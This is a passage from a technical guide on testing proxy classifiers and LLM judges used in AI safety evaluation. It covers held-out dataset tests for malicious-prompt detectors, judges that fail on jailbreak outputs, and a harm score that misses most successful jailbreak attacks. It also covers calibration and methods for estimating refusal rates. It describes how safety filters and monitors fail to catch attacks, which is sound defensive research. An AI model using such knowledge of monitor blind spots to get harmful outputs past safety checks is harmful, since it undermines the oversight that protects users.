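Paired edits and surface baselines expose only the features that someone thought to check. Evaluators can also look for failures without guessing their cause by testing the proxy on a whole group of outputs that was not used to build it, such as all outputs from one model family. If the proxy relies on a habit of the models it was built on, its error rates should rise on models that lack the habit. The test measures the size of the failure but usually doesn't identify its cause.

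### Why a random split repeats the validation setting

Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on a random four-fifths of the labelled outputs and testing it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, so that each output is tested once. This catches a classifier that has memorised individual outputs. However, random selection gives both parts the same mixture of models, topics and styles, so the test estimates the error rate only for more outputs from that mixture.

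Suppose 1,000 labelled outputs come in equal numbers from ten chatbots, and a classifier learns each chatbot's stock refusal. A random test set of 200 contains about 20 outputs from each chatbot, with the same ten stock refusals, so the classifier does very well. Nothing in that result shows what would happen with an eleventh chatbot. To find out, evaluators can train on nine chatbots, test on the tenth, and repeat this with each chatbot in turn:

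result for group i = performance on group i of a proxy built without any data from group i.

The same test works for phrase lists and prompted judges. Building one includes choosing the phrases, wording the instructions, picking examples for the prompt and setting the threshold. If a team adds a phrase to its list after reading outputs from the held-out group, that group becomes part of the validation setting, and the team needs a new one.

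### Choosing the groups from the intended use

The group to hold out should differ from the rest in the way that the use setting is likely to differ from the validation setting:

| Planned use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from a new developer | All models of one family, including fine-tuned versions |
| Requests from a new source | A whole dataset, with any others that share its prompts or methods |
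| Another language | All outputs in one language, and the same requests in every other language |
| Outputs over the coming months | The most recent months |
| New kinds of attack | All outputs from one attack method |

When the held-out data is a time period, the order matters. A team that holds out March and builds its proxy on the months before and after is using later data, which it will not have when the proxy is in use. When the held-out data is a language, leaving the same requests in the training data in other languages would let a classifier rely on recognising the request rather than on assessing the response.

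If two things will change together, such as the model and the type of attack, evaluators should hold out both at once. A proxy may work when only one of them is new but fail when both are.

### Holding out 17 datasets in turn

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the choice of train-test split affects results for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These classifiers classify prompts rather than outputs, and they use a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The test design depends on neither feature, so it also applies to proxies for outputs, although the size of the effect may differ.

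The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two that used the same system prompt, which left 17 to hold out in turn, and compared the results with five-fold cross-validation:

| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
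| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama, the share of malicious and benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test sets, which came from the same sources as the training data, did not reveal this problem, and the AUC on them was 0.997.

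The held-out figures may be slightly too high because Fomin used held-out accuracy to choose which layer of activations to read for most of the models. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them benign, also had exact duplicates in another dataset.

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the prompt's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time on the activations used in the main experiment and 96.6% of the time on features extracted from an earlier layer, compared with about 6% for guessing. In 11 of the 17 datasets, every prompt has the same label, so recognising the dataset is enough to label the prompt correctly. An attack detector could learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is benign without learning anything about attacks.

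It is less certain that this explains the gap. Single-label datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps detect attacks. A new dataset may also contain attacks unlike those in the other datasets, which would lower accuracy even for a classifier with no shortcuts.

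Holding out one dataset at a time can overstate how well a classifier generalizes if similar datasets remain in its training data. The Llama classifier detected 71.1% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of plainly harmful requests, when each dataset was held out separately, but 44.6% when both were held out together. Training on one had apparently helped the classifier detect prompts in the other. A team that expects a new category of harm should therefore test the classifier by holding out every dataset in a category.

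### Reporting the worst group beside the average

The Llama classifier's average accuracy on the held-out datasets, weighted by size, was 81.8%, but its accuracy on HarmBench was only 42.8%. All 400 HarmBench prompts are malicious, so this figure is a sensitivity, and the classifier missed more than half of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 48%, so chance doesn't explain the low score. Someone who relied on the average when planning to screen requests like those in HarmBench would greatly overestimate how many the classifier would catch.

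The average also mixes two kinds of error, because accuracy is sensitivity on an all-malicious dataset and specificity on an all-benign one. With each dataset weighted equally, mean sensitivity was 0.73 over the six all-malicious datasets and mean specificity was 0.94 over the five all-benign ones, for a Youden's J of 0.67. Combining the worst results, a sensitivity of 0.43 on HarmBench and a specificity of 0.83 on the Enron emails, gives a J of 0.25. Adding thousands of easy benign prompts would raise average accuracy without changing either of the worst results.

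A proxy can have a narrow confidence interval around its average performance and still do badly on a new dataset. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC, which is narrow because there were many prompts. But the accuracies on the 17 datasets have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If an eighteenth dataset resembles the other 17 and accuracies vary roughly normally, its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to nearly 100%.

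The worst group's score also needs caution, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be below that group's true accuracy. If a proxy is truly 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and evaluators test 50 outputs per group, the worst group will typically score about 82%. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the size of each group and retesting the worst one on fresh outputs.

If a team knows the mixture of outputs it will receive, it can weight the groups by their share of it. The worst group is a better guide if the mixture is unknown, or if the people who write the prompts can choose the kind that the proxy handles badly. The hardest group can differ between proxies. For example, the detection rate on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the results of software tools, was 98.9% with Llama's activations and 0% with those of the smallest Qwen model.

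### Four judges on the outputs of attacked models

A judge that agreed well with human labels on ordinary responses may later have to assess responses to jailbreak attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large test of this situation. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, both directly, as a baseline, and using four attack methods. They then compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

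People rated the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled another 4,272. The researchers checked 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. On a balanced sample, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it was 0.14 or 0.06. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

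The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Accuracy also varied between topics and, more strongly, between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the same labels were used to select the requests and measure the improvement. Using only these requests would also narrow what the benchmark covers.

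Adding judges helped little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement as one minus the entropy of the judges' votes. With four judges, this is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several requests, average agreement was close to 1, yet the judges mostly disagreed with the human labels. One judge classified 54% of all responses correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three all misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, these two percentages would have been about equal.

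Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper once gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. More importantly, it describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step in rating from 1 to 5. The top three ratings can therefore cover at most 60% of the responses, which rules out 78%.

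The claim that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations has a larger problem. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This biases the sample in the way described earlier for flagged outputs. The labellers never saw most of the obvious refusals, which are the easiest responses for judges to classify.

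A judge's J can depend heavily on which responses are used to measure it. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, 220 of the flagged responses are harmful, and the other 9,000 responses are refusals. A second judge flags 60% of the harmful responses, 46% of the harmless ones that StrongREJECT flagged, and 1% of the refusals. On the 1,000 flagged responses, its J is 0.14, the same as in the study. On all 10,000, its specificity is about 0.95 and its J is 0.55, so it is much better than chance overall despite doing poorly on the difficult cases.

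Responses to direct requests, which no attack had altered, were among the hardest responses from Llama-3.1-8B to judge. This suggests that the filter, and not just the attacks, made the sample difficult. If the judges had failed only because attacks distorted the text, they should have done well on these responses. Separating the two effects would require labels for a random sample of all responses.

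The finding still matters for anyone who counts successful attacks. In the hypothetical example, only 23% of the second judge's flags on all 10,000 responses would be correct, because most of those flags fall on the difficult cases. In the labelled sample, about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. Mu's comparison, which used a different model and other attacks, found that 81% of the flags made using StrongREJECT's instructions were correct.

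Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of harm. The labellers assessed whether a response was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that required accurate or usable instructions would disagree with them about such responses, even if it interpreted the text correctly.

### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds can fail separately

If a score no longer ranks outputs in the category above other outputs, a new threshold cannot fix it. Even when the ranking holds, the score can lose its calibration or its threshold can fail to transfer. A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are in the category. A threshold transfers if it keeps the error rates that evaluators chose it to achieve.

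Calibration can fail alone under label shift, when only prevalence changes. The AUC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the meaning of each score changes:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

A calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for that score fall from 4 to 4/9, or a probability of 31%.

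A threshold can also fail while the score remains calibrated. In this example, exactly the predicted share of outputs is in the category at every score, in both settings:

| Score | Validation: outputs (in category) | Use: outputs (in category) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 (45) | 700 (35) |
| 0.6 | 0 | 200 (120) |
| 0.9 | 100 (90) | 100 (90) |

At a threshold of 0.5, the proxy wrongly flags 10 of 865 outputs outside the category in validation (1.2%) but 90 of 755 in use (12%), even though its AUC rises from 0.83 to 0.89. The false positive rate rises because the use setting contains many ambiguous outputs that were absent from validation.

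Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, checked all three properties of a score for prompts. The score does not assess outputs. It uses a language model's attention, the weights with which the model draws on different parts of its input, to estimate whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Luo and colleagues trained it on 2,000 prompts from one source, then tested it on other prompts from that source and on several changed or new sets. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, and measured the threshold by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

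F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

| Test prompts | AUC | Calibration gap | F1 at 0.5 | F1 after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

On WildJailbreak, a separate dataset, the score still ranked prompts fairly well, but its values were far from real probabilities and the old threshold worked badly. Resetting the threshold with some labelled WildJailbreak prompts recovered part of the lost performance.

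Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. The table does not quite establish this, because AUC and F1 are on different scales and F1 also depends on prevalence. When they weighted both sets to a prevalence of 50%, the best threshold for the original source gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, where the best possible threshold gave 0.796. So this score's threshold transferred well once they adjusted for prevalence and used the source's best threshold instead of 0.5. Thresholds for some other scores transferred poorly, and one gave an F1 of 0.420 where 0.725 was possible.

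Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts. On WildJailbreak, it flagged 0.2% of benign prompts and caught 3% of harmful ones. A threshold that did flag 1% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts would have caught 25% of the harmful ones. The original threshold was too strict for WildJailbreak because fewer of its benign prompts had very high scores.

Recalibrating a proxy on its original source does not reliably improve its calibration on other data. It reduced the calibration gap on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.146, but increased it from 0.041 to 0.171 on English prompts that had been close to calibrated. Evaluators need some labels from the setting where the proxy will be used to tell whether an adjustment has helped.

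The study also shows that a badly built test group can make a score look accurate when it ranks at about chance level. When Luo and colleagues applied a text encoding only to the harmful prompts, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because the score had been detecting the encoding. Any change evaluators introduce for a test should therefore affect outputs inside and outside the category alike.

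Machine translation can introduce artefacts. The AUC on Japanese translations was 0.228, but the translated prompts were 2.4 times as similar to one another as the English originals, so the translation software may have caused much of the failure. Real prompts or outputs in the target language make a better test.

### A score that ranked harmful outcomes backwards

Someone who filters prompts may care more about whether the model will respond with harmful help than about whether the prompt asks for something harmful. To compare the two, Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests and made a second version of each using a jailbreak template. They then generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama Guard 3 to label them.

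With the templates, 27% of harmful requests produced harmful responses, up from 5%. The score still separated harmful from benign requests, although its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. But among the 100 harmful requests with a template, its AUC for predicting which 27 would succeed was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). The failed attack had the higher score in 78% of the pairs of one successful and one failed attack.

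A likely reason is that the model refuses most readily when the harm is easy to recognise, so it tends to decline the highest-scoring prompts. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that templates weaken the signs of harm and separately change how the model decides whether to comply. The templates alone cannot explain the reversed ranking, because it also appeared for the plain requests, although only five of those succeeded.

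The reversal matters when the score is used as a filter. With a threshold that wrongly blocked 5.7% of benign prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Stopping 15% of the successful attacks is still better than the roughly 6% that blocking prompts at random would have stopped. But the filter's 35% detection rate across all harmful prompts greatly overstates how much harm it prevents.

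The AUC was again 0.220 with labels from a second judge, which counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27. Both sets of labels come from language models, and nobody checked them by hand. The AUC varies with the model that responds. It was 0.163 for a Qwen model with ten successes, but 0.491, close to chance, for a Mistral model that complied with 70% of the requests.

When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on outcomes instead of intent, using the same internal features, it predicted success with an AUC of 0.930, or 0.875 when each template type was held out in turn. The features therefore contained information about success, but the original classifier had been trained on labels for intent. Testing it on held-out data with the same kind of labels would have given an AUC of 0.803 without revealing the reversal. The labels in a held-out group therefore need to match the intended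 use as closely as the texts do.

### Code correctness in a new programming language

Running tests on a program takes time and a suitable environment, so developers would like an easier way to predict whether it works. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared several signals from two models that wrote programs and then judged them. They used 454 programming problems, each available in Python, C++ and Java, and ran tests to obtain reference labels. They fitted each trained predictor on programs in one language and evaluated it on programs in another. They split the problems the same way for every language, so no problem appeared in both training and evaluation.

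The simplest signal, output confidence, is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. A direction method scores that state along the line that best separates passing from failing programs. A value probe reads only the small part of the state that appears to control the model's own verdict. The table gives each signal's average AUC for program correctness in the training language and in a new one:

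| Signal | Qwen3-Coder: same language, new language | gpt-oss: same language, new language |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.759, 0.755 | 0.696, 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878, 0.790 | 0.859, 0.693 |
| Direction method | 0.807, 0.799 | 0.760, 0.666 |
| Value probe | 0.861, 0.810 | 0.846, 0.666 |

Output confidence lost the least, under 0.01 for both models. This small loss is expected, because the signal is not fitted to the training language. Apart from a single setting, its scores for Java programs are the same whether the other predictors were trained on Python or C++, so the two averages must be nearly equal. Its quality can still differ between languages. In a related task, predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right, its AUC was about 0.61 for Python and 0.69 for Java.

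A signal can also lose little in a new language and still perform poorly there. On Qwen3-Coder, the probe lost 0.088 but still ranked programs in a new language better than output confidence did, although the difference was not statistically significant. The direction method and the value probe were significantly better than output confidence. On gpt-oss, none of the trained signals was significantly better than output confidence in a new language.

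These signals seem to detect mostly how hard the problem is. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A score that gives every program for the easy problem a 1 and every program for the hard problem a 0 has an AUC of 0.90 over all twenty programs, but only 0.50 among programs for the same problem. Campos and colleagues found the same pattern in a new language, where the overall AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 but those among programs for the same problem were only 0.58 to 0.64. In the training language, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's internal state before the model had written any code did as well overall as one that read the state after the model had seen the program.

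The signals may therefore help a developer decide which problems need testing, but they are of little help in choosing which of several programs to keep. A held-out test can easily miss this limitation, because problems that are hard in Python tend to be hard in Java too.

How well the results generalise depends on what changes and what the signal has to predict. In a new programming language, the value probe predicted Qwen3-Coder's verdicts better than the best signal from outside its family, by about 0.04. But when Campos and colleagues trained verdict predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, the scores for Qwen3-Coder fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. Predictors of program correctness transferred much better between the same two benchmarks. The study cannot establish a general ranking of the signals, because it covers only two models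 and three languages and its results differ by up to 0.02 between repeated runs. A developer who plans to use a signal with another model or language would need to test it there.

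## Estimating how common the category is from an imperfect proxy

Evaluators often need a total rather than a verdict on each output, for example to publish a refusal rate or compare two models' rates. In the first worked example, the phrase rule's total was too high. A short formula can correct it, but the formula relies on the rule's error rates, which often change between settings. The methods that avoid this problem need new labels.

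### Correcting the total with known error rates

Let θ be the prevalence, q1 the sensitivity and q0 the specificity, and let p now stand for the share of outputs that the proxy flags (earlier formulas used p for prevalence). As before, this share combines correct and false flags:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θJ + (1 − q0), where J is q0 + q1 − 1. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

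θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Suppose the phrase rule flags 5.85% of a chatbot's responses, with its usual sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. The category's estimated prevalence is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 1%, so the flagged share is nearly six times the estimate.

Suppose the specificity for this chatbot is really 0.93, perhaps because it apologises more in ordinary answers. The rule then flags 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.07, or 7.83%. An evaluator who still assumes 0.95 gets (0.0783 − 0.05)/0.85, or 3.3%, which is over three times the true rate of 1%. If the true specificity were 0.96, the same assumption would give an estimate slightly below zero.

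Sensitivity matters much less here. If it fell from 0.90 to 0.58, as in the earlier example of changed wording, the estimate would be 0.6%. A one-percentage-point error in specificity moves the estimate by (1 − θ)/J points, and the same error in sensitivity moves it by θ/J points. At a prevalence of 1%, an error in specificity therefore has 99 times the effect.

Even if the error rates have not changed, evaluators know them only from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate as

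[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J².

Here n is the number of unlabelled outputs the proxy classified, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of labelled outputs outside and inside the category. Suppose the phrase rule classified 10,000 responses and its error rates come from the original 900 non-refusals and 100 refusals. The standard error is then 0.89 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 1% runs from 0 to about 2.7%. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling more non-refusals would narrow the interval, but running the rule on another million responses would hardly change it.

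Lee and colleagues adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 200 labels, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, whereas intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did.

Readers could instead have labelled 1,000 random responses from the new chatbot without using the proxy. They would have found about ten refusals, which gives an estimated rate of about 1% with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction has a lower variance than a direct count from the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and there are many labels, J has to exceed about 0.71 for the correction to have a lower variance at even one prevalence. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it has a lower variance at prevalences between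 17% and 83%. For the phrase rule, their condition implies a range of about 8% to 87%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot responses, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Rogan–Gladen's main attraction is therefore that it can reuse labels from another setting, but this reuse is also its main risk.

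### Correcting with labels from the same setting

If readers can label a random sample of the outputs being measured, evaluators no longer have to assume that old error rates still apply. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the labelled sample and uses the proxy to correct for luck in which outputs the sample happened to include:

θ̂ = share of labelled outputs in the category + λ × (share of unlabelled outputs flagged − share of labelled outputs flagged).

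The weight λ comes from *PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic. Setting it to 1 gives the original PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source and their flagged shares are equal on average. The choice of λ affects only the precision. For yes-or-no labels, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value as

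λ* = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)],

where m is the number of labelled outputs.

Suppose the phrase rule flags 47.5% of 10,000 responses to dangerous requests. Readers label another 200 random responses from the same batch and find 108 refusals, or 54%. The rule flags 97 of those refusals and 5 of the other 92 responses, which is 51% of the sample. Because the rule flags more of the sample than of the rest of the batch, the sample probably contains too many refusals. The formula gives λ* ≈ 0.82, so the estimate is

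54% + 0.82 × (47.5% − 51%) = 51.1%.

The 95% interval is about ±3.8 points, compared with ±6.9 for the labels alone. Reaching that precision without the proxy would take about 650 labels.

The gain is much smaller for rare categories. At a prevalence of 1% and with the phrase rule's usual error rates, λ* is about 0.15 and the proxy removes only 13% of the variance. Fixing λ at 1 would raise the variance to about five times that of the labels alone, because false flags add noise.

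Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that when the labels are a random sample and the proxy is imperfect, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no other standard estimator improves on PPI++ with the best λ. They compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of each dataset, or 40 to 50 votes, as labels. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen. Intervals as wide as Rogan–Gladen's are almost useless for a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1.

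### What each method assumes stays fixed

These comparisons favour PPI++ partly because the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the outputs being measured. When they come from a different distribution, the ranking of the methods can reverse.

A common shortcut is to multiply the number of flags by a precision measured earlier. In the original sample, 67% of the phrase rule's flags were correct. If a new chatbot refuses 1% of requests and the rule's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the rule flags 585 of 10,000 responses. The shortcut gives an estimate of 390 refusals among these, but only 90 of the flags are correct. Applying the old rate of missed refusals, 10 in every 865 unflagged responses, adds another 109, for a total of 499, or 5.0% instead of 1%. Both old rates come from a sample in which 10% of responses were refusals, so they bias the estimate towards 10%.

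PPI++ makes the same mistake if evaluators give it the old labels. The original sample had 10% refusals and 13.5% flags, and the best λ for it is about 0.66, so the estimate is

10% + 0.66 × (5.85% − 13.5%) ≈ 5.0%.

With λ = 1/J, or 1.18, the same calculation gives the correct 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proves that PPI++ with this λ is identical to Rogan–Gladen. The choice of λ therefore depends on why the flagged shares differ. With its usual λ, PPI++ treats the difference as sampling error and makes a smaller adjustment, while Rogan–Gladen treats it as a real change in prevalence and multiplies it by 1/J.

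| Method | What has to match the use setting | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | Refusals or answers use different words |
| Old precision and miss rate | The share in the category among flagged and among unflagged outputs | Refusals become rarer |
| PPI++ | The whole labelled sample, normally by random selection | Labels come from another model or period |

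Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping prevalence at 50% in the use setting and varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased, but PPI and the method based on old precision did not. This result covers only shifts that leave P(Ẑ | Z) unchanged, although their abstract describes the estimator as unbiased "under distribution shift".

Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt on both sets of outputs. That is not enough, because the same judge can make more errors on one set than the other, as the HarmBench judge did when it missed more responses that had been rewritten as stories. In an appendix, they acknowledge that differences in length, style or prompt type could break the assumption. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses,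 correcting each group's estimate, and combining the results. This helps if evaluators know which features matter and have enough labels in every group.

The correction also works for more than two categories, such as refusal, partial help and full help. Evaluators then need the probability of each proxy label given each true category, and they invert the matrix of these probabilities instead of dividing by J. Each added category leaves fewer labeled outputs for estimating each probability, so evaluators may have to merge rare categories.

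### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Rogan–Gladen uses only a yes or no from the proxy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses the judge's full score. It uses a labelled sample to fit a curve that converts each score into the average reference label for outputs with that score, then averages the converted scores over all the outputs. This preserves the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.9, which a threshold of 0.5 would discard.

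They compared this method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 human preferences between pairs of responses, using a judge with an average J of about 0.41. When the labelled sample had the same class balance as the test set, the root-mean-square error was 0.009 for the curve and 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. They then changed the balance of the labelled sample and left the test set at about 51%:

| Share in the category among labelled outputs | Bias of the curve | Average size of Rogan–Gladen's bias |
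|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.14 | Under 0.007 |
| 70% | +0.14 | Under 0.007 |

The curve's estimate moved roughly 70% of the way towards the balance of the labelled sample. As with old precision, this happened because the average label at a given score depends on how common the category is. Rogan–Gladen avoids this error, but its estimate is less precise. The test changed only the class balance, so it doesn't show how either method performs when the wording changes.

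Landesberg and Narayan check whether a curve still works in a new setting by labeling 50 to 200 outputs there and averaging the difference between each reference label and the curve's prediction. If the average is clearly different from zero, evaluators should refit the curve or decline to report a level.

Their main benchmark had five chatbot configurations answer 4,961 prompts. They fitted the curve on one configuration and tested it on the other four. It carried over to a copy of the same model, a larger model and a version with different instructions. It failed on the fourth, which was designed to give confusing, low-quality responses, and overstated their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the benchmark shows how well a cheap model can approximate an expensive model's scores, which is easier than approximating people's.

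A bias of 0.31 is easy to detect, but a sample this small can miss errors that matter when the category is rare. In the earlier example, the estimate was 3.3% and the true rate was 1%. Among 50 labelled responses, evaluators would expect 1.7 refusals at the estimated rate and 0.5 at the true rate, so finding none would be unsurprising in either case. An average error near zero can also hide opposite errors in different groups, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking bands of scores separately when more detail is needed.

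The labels for this test come from a random sample of the new setting, so evaluators can also use them for PPI++. If only one setting matters, PPI++ is usually simpler than testing and then reusing an old calibration. The test is more useful for a team with dozens of models or time periods, because every setting that passes can share a large calibration sample.

### Why comparisons between models can point the wrong way

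The equation p = θJ + (1 − q0) also shows why a weak proxy is hard to correct. If J is 0.10, a 10-point rise in prevalence raises the flagged share by only one point. Rogan–Gladen divides by J to recover the real change, which also multiplies any error in the flagged share or the specificity by 1/J, or ten in this case. PPI++ with labels from the same setting avoids this because λ* shrinks along with J, so the estimate relies increasingly on the labels.

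When evaluators compare models A and B with the same calibration, the estimated difference is (pB − pA)/J, which is correct only if the judge has the same error rates for both. Suppose the calibration comes from model B, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for model A differ from those for B by Δq1 and Δq0. Fiedler shows that the bias in A's estimate is then

[θA·Δq1 − (1 − θA)·Δq0] / JB.

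For the chatbot whose specificity was 0.93 instead of 0.95, this gives 0.99 × 0.02/0.85, or 2.3 percentage points, which is the gap between 1% and 3.3%.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. A large ΔJ is a reason not to use the same calibration for both models. A small ΔJ is only weak evidence that sharing one is safe, because sensitivity and specificity can shift in opposite directions and leave J nearly unchanged. WildGuard's J barely changed when Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories, yet if half the stories were harmful, a Rogan–Gladen estimate using the error rates from the original responses would be 41%. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

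Fiedler's main experiment used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology and law. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges then read each solution without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

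In biology, J was far lower for Gemma's solutions than for Qwen's. It was 0.094 against 0.382 with Mistral Large as the judge, and 0.181 against 0.528 with Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 was in fact more accurate than Qwen by 4.8 percentage points, but most of the methods put it behind:

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points (95% interval) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
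| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Applying Qwen's calibration to Gemma 3 made the raw comparison worse, and the intervals did not show that its direction was wrong. Most of the difference between the models was in the judges' sensitivity, although Fiedler emphasizes their low specificity for Gemma. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so using Qwen's rates for Gemma treated many correct solutions as wrong. With these figures, the bias formula predicts an estimate of Gemma's accuracy about 46 percentage points too low. The actual estimate was 24.4%, and the true accuracy was 76.6%.

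PPI++ correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead but greatly overstated its lead. Fiedler calls these estimates upward-biased, but an unlucky split may be a better explanation, since PPI++ is unbiased, or very nearly so, when the calibration questions are chosen at random, as they were here. All the results come from a single split of 717 questions. With J this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled third, where Gemma may have done unusually well. The two judges used the same labelled questions, so their similar results are not independent evidence of a bias.

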